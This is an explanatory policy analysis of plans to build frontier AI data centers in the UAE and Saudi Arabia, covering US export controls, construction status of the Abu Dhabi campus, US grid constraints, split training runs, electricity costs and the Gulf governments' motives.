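# Siting Frontier AI Training Clusters in Autocratic States: The Debate over the Gulf

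## The planned Gulf clusters and the dispute over them

American technology companies are working with the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to build AI data centers in the Gulf. Some of the planned sites would be large enough to train frontier AI, the most capable models. The biggest, in Abu Dhabi, would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling in May 2025. Neither country's rulers can be voted out. The dispute is over whether the projects strengthen the United States by giving it energy, money and a region tied to American technology, or whether they give autocratic governments some control over computing infrastructure that may decide the balance of power between states.

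### Weights, chips and gigawatts

A modern AI model is essentially a file of numbers called model weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Over weeks or months, chips repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. Anyone who copies the finished file has the model. Running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference.

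Both kinds of work use compute, the computing capacity of specialized chips in data centers. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best of these chips, so the US government can require sellers to get a license before exporting them and can attach conditions to that license.

Training and inference make different demands on a site, though a large enough cluster can do either. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Marks describes inference as price-sensitive work that moves easily between data centers. Frontier training, according to Marks, is done by a few laboratories that run multibillion-dollar jobs and need steady access to the newest chips.

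The industry measures such sites by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. For the first Abu Dhabi cluster, the partners chose Nvidia's GB300 system. One GB300 server holds 72 chips and consumes about 140 kilowatts, according to an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce cited in Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. A gigawatt would therefore power about 7,000 of these servers, or some 510,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a similar figure of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

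Chips of different generations vary widely in speed, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, puts the first 200 megawatts (MW) of the Abu Dhabi cluster at about 253,000 H100-equivalents and the cost at $7.6 billion. It projects about 2 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. The full cluster would have about eight times the compute of the first 200 MW for five times the power, presumably because later buildings would get newer chips.

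In December 2025 more than 5,000 workers were on the Abu Dhabi site, and builders had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 MW, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). At its full 5 GW, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current UAE demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

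### From chip limits to license-free access

In October 2023, the Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for parts of the Middle East. Officials feared that China, which could not buy the chips directly, would get them through the region. ThePrint reported that one focus of the concern was G42, an Emirati AI company with historic ties to China. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration went further with the diffusion framework, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to start complying.

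The Abu Dhabi announcement came that same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW UAE–US AI Campus on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (the operators of the largest cloud data centers) and for cloud providers they approved, and the UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology. The department described the campus mainly as a platform for serving customers within 2,000 miles, which is inference work.

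A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first named project on the site, a 1 GW cluster with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It described the cluster as part of a program to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". As part of the deal, the UAE would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture in the United States. The country also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same month, Saudi Arabia launched its own company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund.

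Approval of chip exports lagged behind the announcements. As of July 2025, the Commerce Department had no plan to approve Nvidia chips for G42 itself, which was to receive about a fifth of those in the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). On November 19, 2025, the department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that they meet what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute memo considers the number modest and the precedent more important. By TrendForce's power estimate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, a third of the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

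In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that it would move the UAE into a favored group of countries, citing its status as a major defense partner. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) gives the UAE government and approved companies license-free access to advanced computing items. The only Emirati companies approved so far are G42 and its unit Core42. Their approval lapses on April 6, 2027 unless the government acts, according to *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe. The Edge Singapore reported that eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, can also bring AI chips into the UAE without a license.

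One sentence of the export rule provided for favorable review of license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had earlier used a digital currency from a firm linked to the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule and its security risks.

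Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than the UAE. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restores license requirements for three groups of countries. The Biden-era controls had applied to Gulf countries through one of these groups, D:4. The UAE left D:4 with the July upgrade. Saudi Arabia was in D:4 when the Biden-era controls began and, unless the bureau has since reclassified it, needs licenses for its chips.

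### What stands in December 2026

The UAE plans 5 GW of capacity and Saudi Arabia plans slightly more. Much less is under construction, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi is behind its builders' earlier schedule.

Under the May 2025 terms, G42 pays for Stargate UAE's buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center. OODA Loop's *OpenAI commits to giant U.A.E. data center in global expansion* reported at the time that only the first 200 MW had a completion date, the end of 2026, and that the partners had not finalized the rest. Five months later, G42 was still discussing the campus's remaining 4 GW with other American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

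The target date for the first 200 MW has since changed. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala, promised it for the third quarter of 2026. By September 2026 Khazna, the G42-backed developer building the campus, had told Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues that it was "on track" for the fourth quarter (*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 expected operation sometime in 2026 but gave no specific date. A November 17 press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". No report that the cluster was running had appeared by early December.

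Epoch AI's entry does not independently confirm the site's status in late 2026, because its latest satellite image dates from November 16, 2025. That image shows the first two buildings partly constructed and no clear sign of others. The entry is dated November 23, 2026, but both the current capacity it lists, 0 MW, and the 200 MW it expects from the first two buildings from December 1 are projections. Epoch AI extrapolated the December date by comparing the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, that was further along but progressing more slowly. Its median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt also assumes that work on eight more buildings started from about December 2025.

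OpenAI's tenancy is also less certain than the original announcement suggested. The company had planned eventually to take 20% of the campus, which is the 1 GW of Stargate UAE. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that in September 2026 it still had not signed a lease. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), the Journal's story, described the deal as apparently stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal. It told Reuters of "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities", which does not mention the lease. Fattah and colleagues add that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and that the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

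OpenAI still does business in the UAE. On November 2, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI made a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to government, businesses and schools. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a government pilot already runs OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE. But these are sales of inference, which OpenAI can make without renting a gigawatt of capacity there. As of early December, there was no news of a signed lease.

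Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026 have led Emirati officials to consider spreading the later phases across the country instead of building them on the original site. Sources told Reuters that the first phase is to stay where it is, with added protection, and G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

Saudi Arabia's numbers are mostly targets. Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, and says the war has not delayed it. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates for 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. American companies are also building in the kingdom. Fattah and colleagues report that Amazon will make up to 50 MW available in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, as part of a wider collaboration, and that Microsoft planned to open a Saudi data center region to customers in November 2026. Marks calls the announced training partnerships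 "thin" and finds a substantially larger volume of inference contracts.

### Why the host governments count as autocracies

Two widely used measures put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in their lowest category. Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates both "Not Free". The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which sorts governments by how rulers obtain power, classes both as closed autocracies, meaning states without multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. In the UAE, the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president from among themselves, and voters elect only half of an advisory council. The Saudi king appoints all members of his advisory assembly.

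For data centers, the companies' close ties to the state matter in practice. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Saudi crown prince chairs the fund that owns Humain. Much of the disagreement is about how reliable these governments are as partners of the United States, which neither Freedom House nor V-Dem measures.

### The two sides

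Supporters believe that more compute yields more capable AI, and that the United States must therefore add compute faster than China does. The Gulf states have energy, land and capital, and their governments can approve construction quickly. Mohammed Soliman argues in the Middle East Institute memo that partnerships there would let American companies serve Asia and Africa from sites that Washington has approved, and would keep the region on the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centers, cloud software, models and applications that an AI service needs. On this view, refusing such partnerships would leave the market to Chinese suppliers. Soliman has maintained this position since the war began. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) calls it misguided to read the strikes on Amazon's data centers as the end of the Gulf's ambitions.

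Opponents worry about the host government's control over the data centers. It can regulate a data center, cut off its power or seize it, and its security services may be able to access the model weights inside. Opponents also worry that chips, or rented time on them, will reach China, and that Gulf investors will gain influence over the AI companies they finance. Marks, who writes as an analyst of the Saudi plan rather than a campaigner against it, compares the host to a landlord whose tenant cannot easily leave, because the data, the weights and the customer connections are all on the landlord's property. Others object to the terms of the deal. After the July 2026 rule, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the administration had significantly relaxed its controls on the UAE and that it was unclear what the United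 States had received in return.

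## Whether US power shortages push training abroad

The energy argument for Gulf clusters is that growing training runs will need more power at a single site than US grids can connect in time, so companies will train abroad, where a government can deliver the power sooner. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group said in Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* that the Gulf would help companies through three to five years of tight US supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made an early version of the argument in late 2024. It estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while forecasts had US generation growing by only 30 GW. It concluded that, on those trends, most new AI capacity would have to go abroad.

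The US shortage is real. But companies have other ways around it, and so far the Gulf has not been the faster one.

### How much power one run needs

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest single training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The low end is four times the capacity of Stargate UAE, and the high end is more than three times that of the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

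EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power grows more slowly because chips do more work per watt each year (the forecast uses a gain of 33–52%) and because runs last longer (10–20% a year), which spreads the same work over more days. Dividing 4.2 by 1.4 and then by 1.15 gives growth in power of about 2.6-fold a year, with a full range of 2.2 to 2.9. At the low end of that range, the power needed for a training run would rise from 100 MW in 2025 to about 5 GW in 2030.

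The forecast depends heavily on how long Epoch AI assumes training runs will last. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks releasing an outdated model. In the forecast, companies respond by building bigger clusters, but Epoch AI concedes that they might instead slow the growth of compute. It also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. Money is another limit, since a single cluster on this path could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

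Newer figures fit the lower half of the range better. As of November 2026, the largest operating site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone. The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, or roughly 2.7 GW with cooling. EPRI and Epoch AI had expected training runs of 1–2 GW by 2028. Fairwater could host one if Microsoft gave most of the site to a single job, which owners of large data centers often have no reason to do.

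The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by spring 2028, well above Fairwater. A company could still start and finish a larger site by then, so Fairwater's shortfall is only weak evidence of a slowdown. A 4 GW training run in 2030 looks plausible. Reaching 16 GW at one site would require a project about six times the size of the largest one Epoch AI now tracks.

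### Splitting a run across several sites

A 5 GW run needs a 5 GW site only if all the chips have to be in the same place. Developers can split a run across several sites using data parallelism, in which each site holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. At each training step, the sites calculate how the model's weights should change, exchange their results, and apply the combined change. Thousands of expensive chips could sit idle during these exchanges.

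Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW cluster split among 23 data centers, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each would sit beside an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW to spare. For a model with 72 trillion weights, each batch of data would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown under 5%. Light covers the distance in 24 milliseconds, so the bigger problem is the volume of data, which would require each link to have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

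Nobody has split a training run across sites at anything like 10 GW, though Google has trained models across several campuses and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Long links add points of failure, and the builder needs permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to take the largest single site they can get and to split runs only when they must. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft, Google and others as already building linked gigawatt-scale sites, which could divide a 10 GW run into ten 1 GW blocks.

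This considerably weakens the second step. The United States already has one site of about a gigawatt and two more close to that size. If a company can link several such sites, the Gulf's most distinctive offer, 5 GW in one place, is convenient but no longer necessary.

### Queues, turbines and permits

Connecting a gigawatt to the US grid is still hard. A developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines, substations and power plants could serve the new customer at the hottest or coldest hour of the year. If they couldn't, somebody has to build more of them, and other applicants are waiting too. Epoch AI puts the processing time for US requests above 200 MW at over 55 months. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center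 for Strategic and International Studies.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) came to a similar view in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. According to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan 2026), the agency finds that a data center takes two or three years to build, while a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites under construction worldwide that will need around 50 GW, about the peak demand of Great Britain. It expects data centers to use about 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year by 2030, double the current figure.

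Analysts disagree about whether the US is short of electricity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough but struggles to deliver it to data center sites. CSIS holds that the country has effectively no spare capacity. Both can be right, because spare capacity varies with demand. Utilities size the grid for peak demand, and Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* points out that it has power to spare for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that existing US grids could take on 76 GW of new data centers if these cut their use for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. Training runs can tolerate such cuts better than services with customers waiting for answers.

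Spare US power capacity at peak hours is shrinking. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) that the country adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at the peak, and that spare capacity will fall below zero by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, already fell short in its auction for 2027–28, securing a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%.

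New gas plants would help, but utilities cannot build them quickly. A large gas turbine or a power plant's transformer now takes three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a new plant takes at least four years from planning to operation. In PJM's territory, permitting accounted for 29% of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23%. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed grid agreements.

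It is less clear how much this has slowed data centers. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) puts US capacity planned for 2026 at 12 GW and finds that nearly half of it faces delay or cancellation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about delays are often overblown, and they forecast a US buildout "going from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030".

Those two figures are almost certainly yearly additions, though the 2026 article does not say so explicitly. It also forecasts that sales of on-site power equipment for data centers will pass 50 GW a year by 2029, and that such equipment will power well over half of new sites. That would make no sense if the country added only 84 GW over the whole period. The 84 GW figure is easy to confuse with a CSIS estimate, based on older SemiAnalysis data, that over 80 GW in total could come online by 2030. Assuming a straight line between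 the two figures, yearly additions sum to about 260 GW in five years. The IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity worldwide by the end of the decade, so the SemiAnalysis forecast is best treated as a ceiling.

### Power plants at the data center

Developers who cannot wait for grid power can generate their own electricity on site, an approach known as behind-the-meter power. IFP recommended this in 2024 as the most practical way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States. In October 2025 Epoch AI still knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Eight months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that many leading developers were planning sites of 5 GW or more in Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get.

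Developers want on-site power plants for speed, and are asking for them to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. Some avoid the turbine backlog by buying fuel cells or large piston engines. Developers also save on backup equipment, because AI companies have begun to accept more downtime. Many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and a target of 99% availability, which allows more than three days of outage a year. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid.

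The IEA is less optimistic about on-site power. In spring 2026 it counted 70 GW of proposed on-site capacity but only 5.6 GW under construction, nearly all of it in the United States, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. It estimates that on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers by 2030, Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports. Enlit World explains that developers add batteries because an AI cluster's large, rapid swings in demand strain a gas plant without grid backup. Developers also have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses, according to Energy Central.

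SemiAnalysis expects more on-site equipment in 2029 alone than the IEA expects in total by 2030. Even by the IEA's lower numbers, the 5.6 GW under construction in spring was already more than the entire planned Abu Dhabi campus.

In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The group's other work also supports this view. Its study of split training runs concludes that utilities' reluctance to serve multi-gigawatt sites is unlikely to slow AI much. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that expanding planned sites in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. That calculation assumes a national project with emergency powers to requisition electricity,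 so it shows that the power exists but is little guide to how soon a private company could get it.

Construction records fit the optimistic view. The largest US sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, grew from about 300 MW of running capacity in April 2026 to about 824 MW by November. That increase is more than twice the capacity that the first Abu Dhabi phase will have when it opens.

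These sites did start arranging their power before the queues grew as long as they are now. A company that starts looking today for a gigawatt in 2029 faces a tighter market, and the Gulf could be useful to it, but this is a narrower claim than saying that training runs are being forced abroad. The Gulf would still have to compete with Texas gas. It also has few potential customers in the near term, because American frontier laboratories have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as Marks notes.

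### Cheaper power and faster power

Advocates of Gulf sites often offer low prices and quick delivery as one advantage. They are worth very different amounts.

The Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing is $0.048 per kWh, against a US industrial average near $0.09, according to figures Marks cites from KAPSARC, a Saudi state-backed energy research center. A 1 GW data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, so the 4.2-cent difference would save about $370 million a year.

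Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $37.9 billion, or about $7.6 billion a year when written off over five years. Its 10 GW example implies a lower estimate of $24 billion per gigawatt, based on about $90 billion for construction and $150 billion for servers. Neither column includes staff, maintenance or interest.

| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Capital of $37.9 billion | Capital of $24 billion |
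|---|---|---|
| Capital, over five years | $7.58 billion | $4.80 billion |
| Electricity at $0.09 per kWh | $0.79 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Electricity at $0.048 per kWh | $0.42 billion | $0.42 billion |
| Saving from the Saudi price | 4.4% of total | 6.6% of total |
| Saving if electricity were free | 9.4% of total | 14.1% of total |

KAPSARC estimates that Saudi prices reduce the total cost of owning a data center by 30%. Cheaper electricity cannot account for a saving that large in an AI cluster, since even free power would reduce the total cost by less than 15%. Nvidia's chips are by far the largest expense, and they cost no less in Saudi Arabia.

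KAPSARC's 30% may hold for a landlord who pays for the building while the tenant brings the chips. At the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI quotes, construction spread over 20 years costs $600 million a year per gigawatt. Electricity at US prices brings the total to about $1.4 billion, and the Saudi tariff would cut that by roughly 26%, close to KAPSARC's figure. But a company deciding where to train a model also has to pay for the chips, which reduces its saving to around 5%.

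Opening sooner is worth far more than saving on electricity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring an AI company tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Even at $10 billion, a month's delay costs over $800 million, more than two years of savings from Saudi electricity. This explains why xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid well above the grid price for power from rented mobile gas generators in Memphis. If on-site generation doubled the US electricity price, a gigawatt would cost about 9% more to run on the higher capital estimate, but the owner might still make more money overall by opening a month or two earlier.

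The Gulf's energy case depends on how soon it can deliver power. Its governments have an advantage in principle, because a state that owns the utility and issues the permits can skip disputes that hold up an American project for years. Greg Allen of CSIS told Axios that both countries are counting on their ability to build electrical infrastructure rapidly.

### New power stations, heat and water in the Gulf

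The cheap tariff reflects the average cost of power from existing plants, but gigawatt campuses will need new plants and transmission lines. Running the 5 GW campus at full capacity would take about 44 billion kWh a year, which Zanon puts at a quarter of current UAE demand. It is about 1% of US demand.

In KAPSARC's high-growth scenario, AI data centers use up to 11.6% of Saudi electricity by 2030. Marks points out that the state can quietly cover the gap between the tariff and the real cost of generation while data centers use 1% of the country's power, but at 11% the subsidy becomes a budget problem. Utilities, other industries, households or the data centers themselves would then have to pay the difference. Charging the data centers would narrow the price advantage.

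Gulf utilities also buy turbines and transformers from a world market with long backlogs. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a timeline of two to six years for turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and advanced chip packaging. A Gulf government can speed up its own permits and grid connections, but not the supply of turbines or memory chips.

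Summer afternoons in the Gulf often pass 45°C. In that heat, cooling equipment uses more electricity, gas turbines produce less, and household air conditioning use peaks. Evaporative cooling is more efficient, but the Gulf states have little fresh water, and desalinating seawater also takes energy. Marks says large AI campuses will require additional desalination plants.

Heat and scarce water don't rule out the Gulf sites. If heat raised the power for cooling and other overhead from 20% to 40% of what the chips use, each gigawatt of computing would need another 200 MW, but at the Saudi tariff the total electricity bill would still be well below the American one. Heat and scarce water mostly cause delays and use up capacity, because the state must build more before a campus can run at full power. Those delays weaken the Gulf's main advantage, which was speed.

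### Canada, the Nordic countries and Australia

If US companies do need power abroad, they could look to democracies, which some proponents of a democratic AI coalition would prefer for political reasons. A 5 GW campus would use a smaller share of national electricity output in Canada or Australia than in the UAE. Canada generates roughly 600 billion kWh a year, more than half of it from hydropower, and the campus would use about 7% of that. Australia generates a little under 300 billion kWh, so the share would be around 15%. Norway generates about 150 billion kWh, almost all from hydropower, but the campus would use more than a quarter of it, about the same share as in the UAE. Canada and the Nordic countries also have cold air for most of the year, which reduces the power and water needed for cooling. Australia has land, gas and strong sunshine, but much of the country has the same problems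 of heat and dryness as the Gulf.

The evidence on speed is thinner, and what exists is discouraging for Europe. Techdirt's *‘AI’ Power Drain Could Cause Data Centers To Run Out Of Power* (2024) reports that TD Cowen analysts put the wait for a new data center connection at eight years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook names two Nordic countries, Denmark and Finland, alongside Texas and Northern Virginia, as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.

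A 5 GW campus in any of these countries would therefore probably face the same wait for lines and equipment as one in Virginia, unless it generated its own power. That could be possible in gas-rich parts of Canada and Australia, as in Texas. Smaller sites of a few hundred megawatts near existing Nordic or Canadian hydropower are easier to supply. If training runs can be split across sites as Epoch AI expects, sites of that size could also contribute to a frontier run.

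## Why Gulf governments want AI data centers

American companies can look for power elsewhere, but Gulf governments want the data centers badly enough to offer land, cheap electricity and much of the capital. The governments need income after oil, which is the usual explanation for their interest. But the rent from data centers is small compared with the sums in their plans, so they must have other motives too.

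### Income after oil

The UAE wants 20% of its non-oil GDP to come from AI by 2031, according to government strategists cited in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The country's national strategy puts AI's contribution at $91 billion. The consultancy PwC forecasts $96 billion for the UAE in 2030 and at least $135 billion for Saudi Arabia, or 12–14% of each economy, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

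Most of the gains in forecasts like these come from using AI in banks, hospitals, oil fields and ministries. A country can get those gains while renting its computing from abroad. Hosting adds modest rent. A landlord who supplies the building and power but not the chips spends about $1 billion a year per gigawatt, based on the construction cost Epoch AI quotes and the Saudi electricity tariff. If the landlord charged 50% more than that, 5 GW would bring in under $8 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $91 billion. To earn more, the host has to own the chips and sell the computing, or own the services that run on the chips. G42 and Humain are trying to do both.

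### Selling electricity as computation

Gulf states can't easily send electricity to Kenya or India, but they can use it to run AI models and sell the output there over undersea cables. In the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Khazna's chief executive compares this strategy to the airline Emirates, which helped make the UAE a hub for travelers. Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the country to export intelligence instead of energy. The company describes its data centers as "AI token factories", according to The National (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token, so this is a plan to sell inference.

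A solar project in Abu Dhabi is the best evidence that Gulf governments are serious about AI data centers. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes it as combining 5.2 GW of solar panels with a very large battery. The state energy company Masdar had planned to use it to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but now intends most of the electricity for data centers. New solar power in the region is extremely cheap. One Saudi project won its contract in October 2025 at 1.1 cents per kWh.

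Alexander notes that Gulf governments have traditionally sold gas to power stations well below the market price. If a state could have exported that gas, using it to power a data center costs the state export revenue, which the electricity tariff doesn't reflect.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala calls compute the biggest bottleneck in the AI buildout, ahead of energy and capital, as Stanciuc reports in *Mubadala CEO* (2026). The Gulf has plenty of energy and capital, but if Al Mubarak is right, the scarcest input is the one for which it depends on Nvidia and Washington.

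### An American stake in their security

Phenomenal World describes Gulf AI investment as "protection money" that the monarchies put into an industry central to the American economy, expecting Washington to help keep them in power in return. The article points out that Saudi Arabia's chip deal of November 2025 came after a defense agreement that included F-35 fighters. That timing suggests that the two governments treated chips and weapons as one package. It doesn't show that one was given in exchange for the other, and the article quotes no official who says so.

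Gulf governments could still plausibly want data centers as a way to secure American protection. According to *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026), Gulf sovereign wealth funds already serve foreign policy as well as savings. A data center also ties the United States to the host more closely than a shareholding does. A Saudi fund can own American shares without bringing any American assets into the kingdom, whereas Washington might want to defend a campus full of American chips and run by American companies. However, Phenomenal World takes Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers as evidence that hosts can't rely on such protection.

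### Domestic capability and Sheikh Tahnoon's reported belief

The UAE also wants to make its own AI. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes a deliberate move from consumer to producer, led in Abu Dhabi by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon models. The obstacle is a shortage of people in a country of just over 10 million, and the BBC found no Gulf AI company with the standing of OpenAI or China's DeepSeek. But recruitment is improving. Alexander cites Boston Consulting Group data in which the UAE attracted 6% of the 208,000 international moves by skilled workers that the firm counted, double its 2024 share.

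Gulf rulers have another reason to want AI, which is that it could reduce the need for low-skilled foreign workers. Migrants make up over 90% of the population in the UAE and Qatar, by Alexander's figures, so few of the people who lost jobs would be citizens. Saudi Arabia is less able to absorb job losses, since around 15% of its young people are already unemployed.

A foreign government official told two of the CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly every domain. According to the official, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, believes that AI will soon be able to do any human-level job and that this will revolutionize the economy and national security.

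This account comes from one unnamed source in another government, and Sheikh Tahnoon had not publicly commented on the subject when CSIS published it in January 2025. Some circumstantial evidence supports it. Sheikh Tahnoon has met repeatedly with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and G42 told CSIS that it wanted 10 to 100 times the data center capacity in its Microsoft agreement. But an investor who merely expected AI to be a good business might do the same. If the account is accurate, income from renting out compute hardly matters to the UAE, because it has only about a million citizens and compute would serve as a workforce.

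### Prestige

In 2017 the UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI, and its ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba, still mentions it in speeches. In September 2025 MBZUAI released K2 Think, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifa’s contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), a statement on the president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, called it the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model, an unusual endorsement from a head of state. The researchers had built K2 Think from Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba releases for free, so its prestige did not depend on a gigawatt campus or on training a frontier model from scratch.

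### The landlord's position

Marks compares the Saudi state to a landlord that owns the building, supplies the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings chips, models and customers. In return, the state earns rent, builds up local construction, power and cooling industries, and keeps the option of moving into more valuable layers of the AI stack later. For now, the state is largely paying itself, because its sovereign wealth fund finances Humain, a state infrastructure fund has committed $1.2 billion, and the energy ministry builds the power plants.

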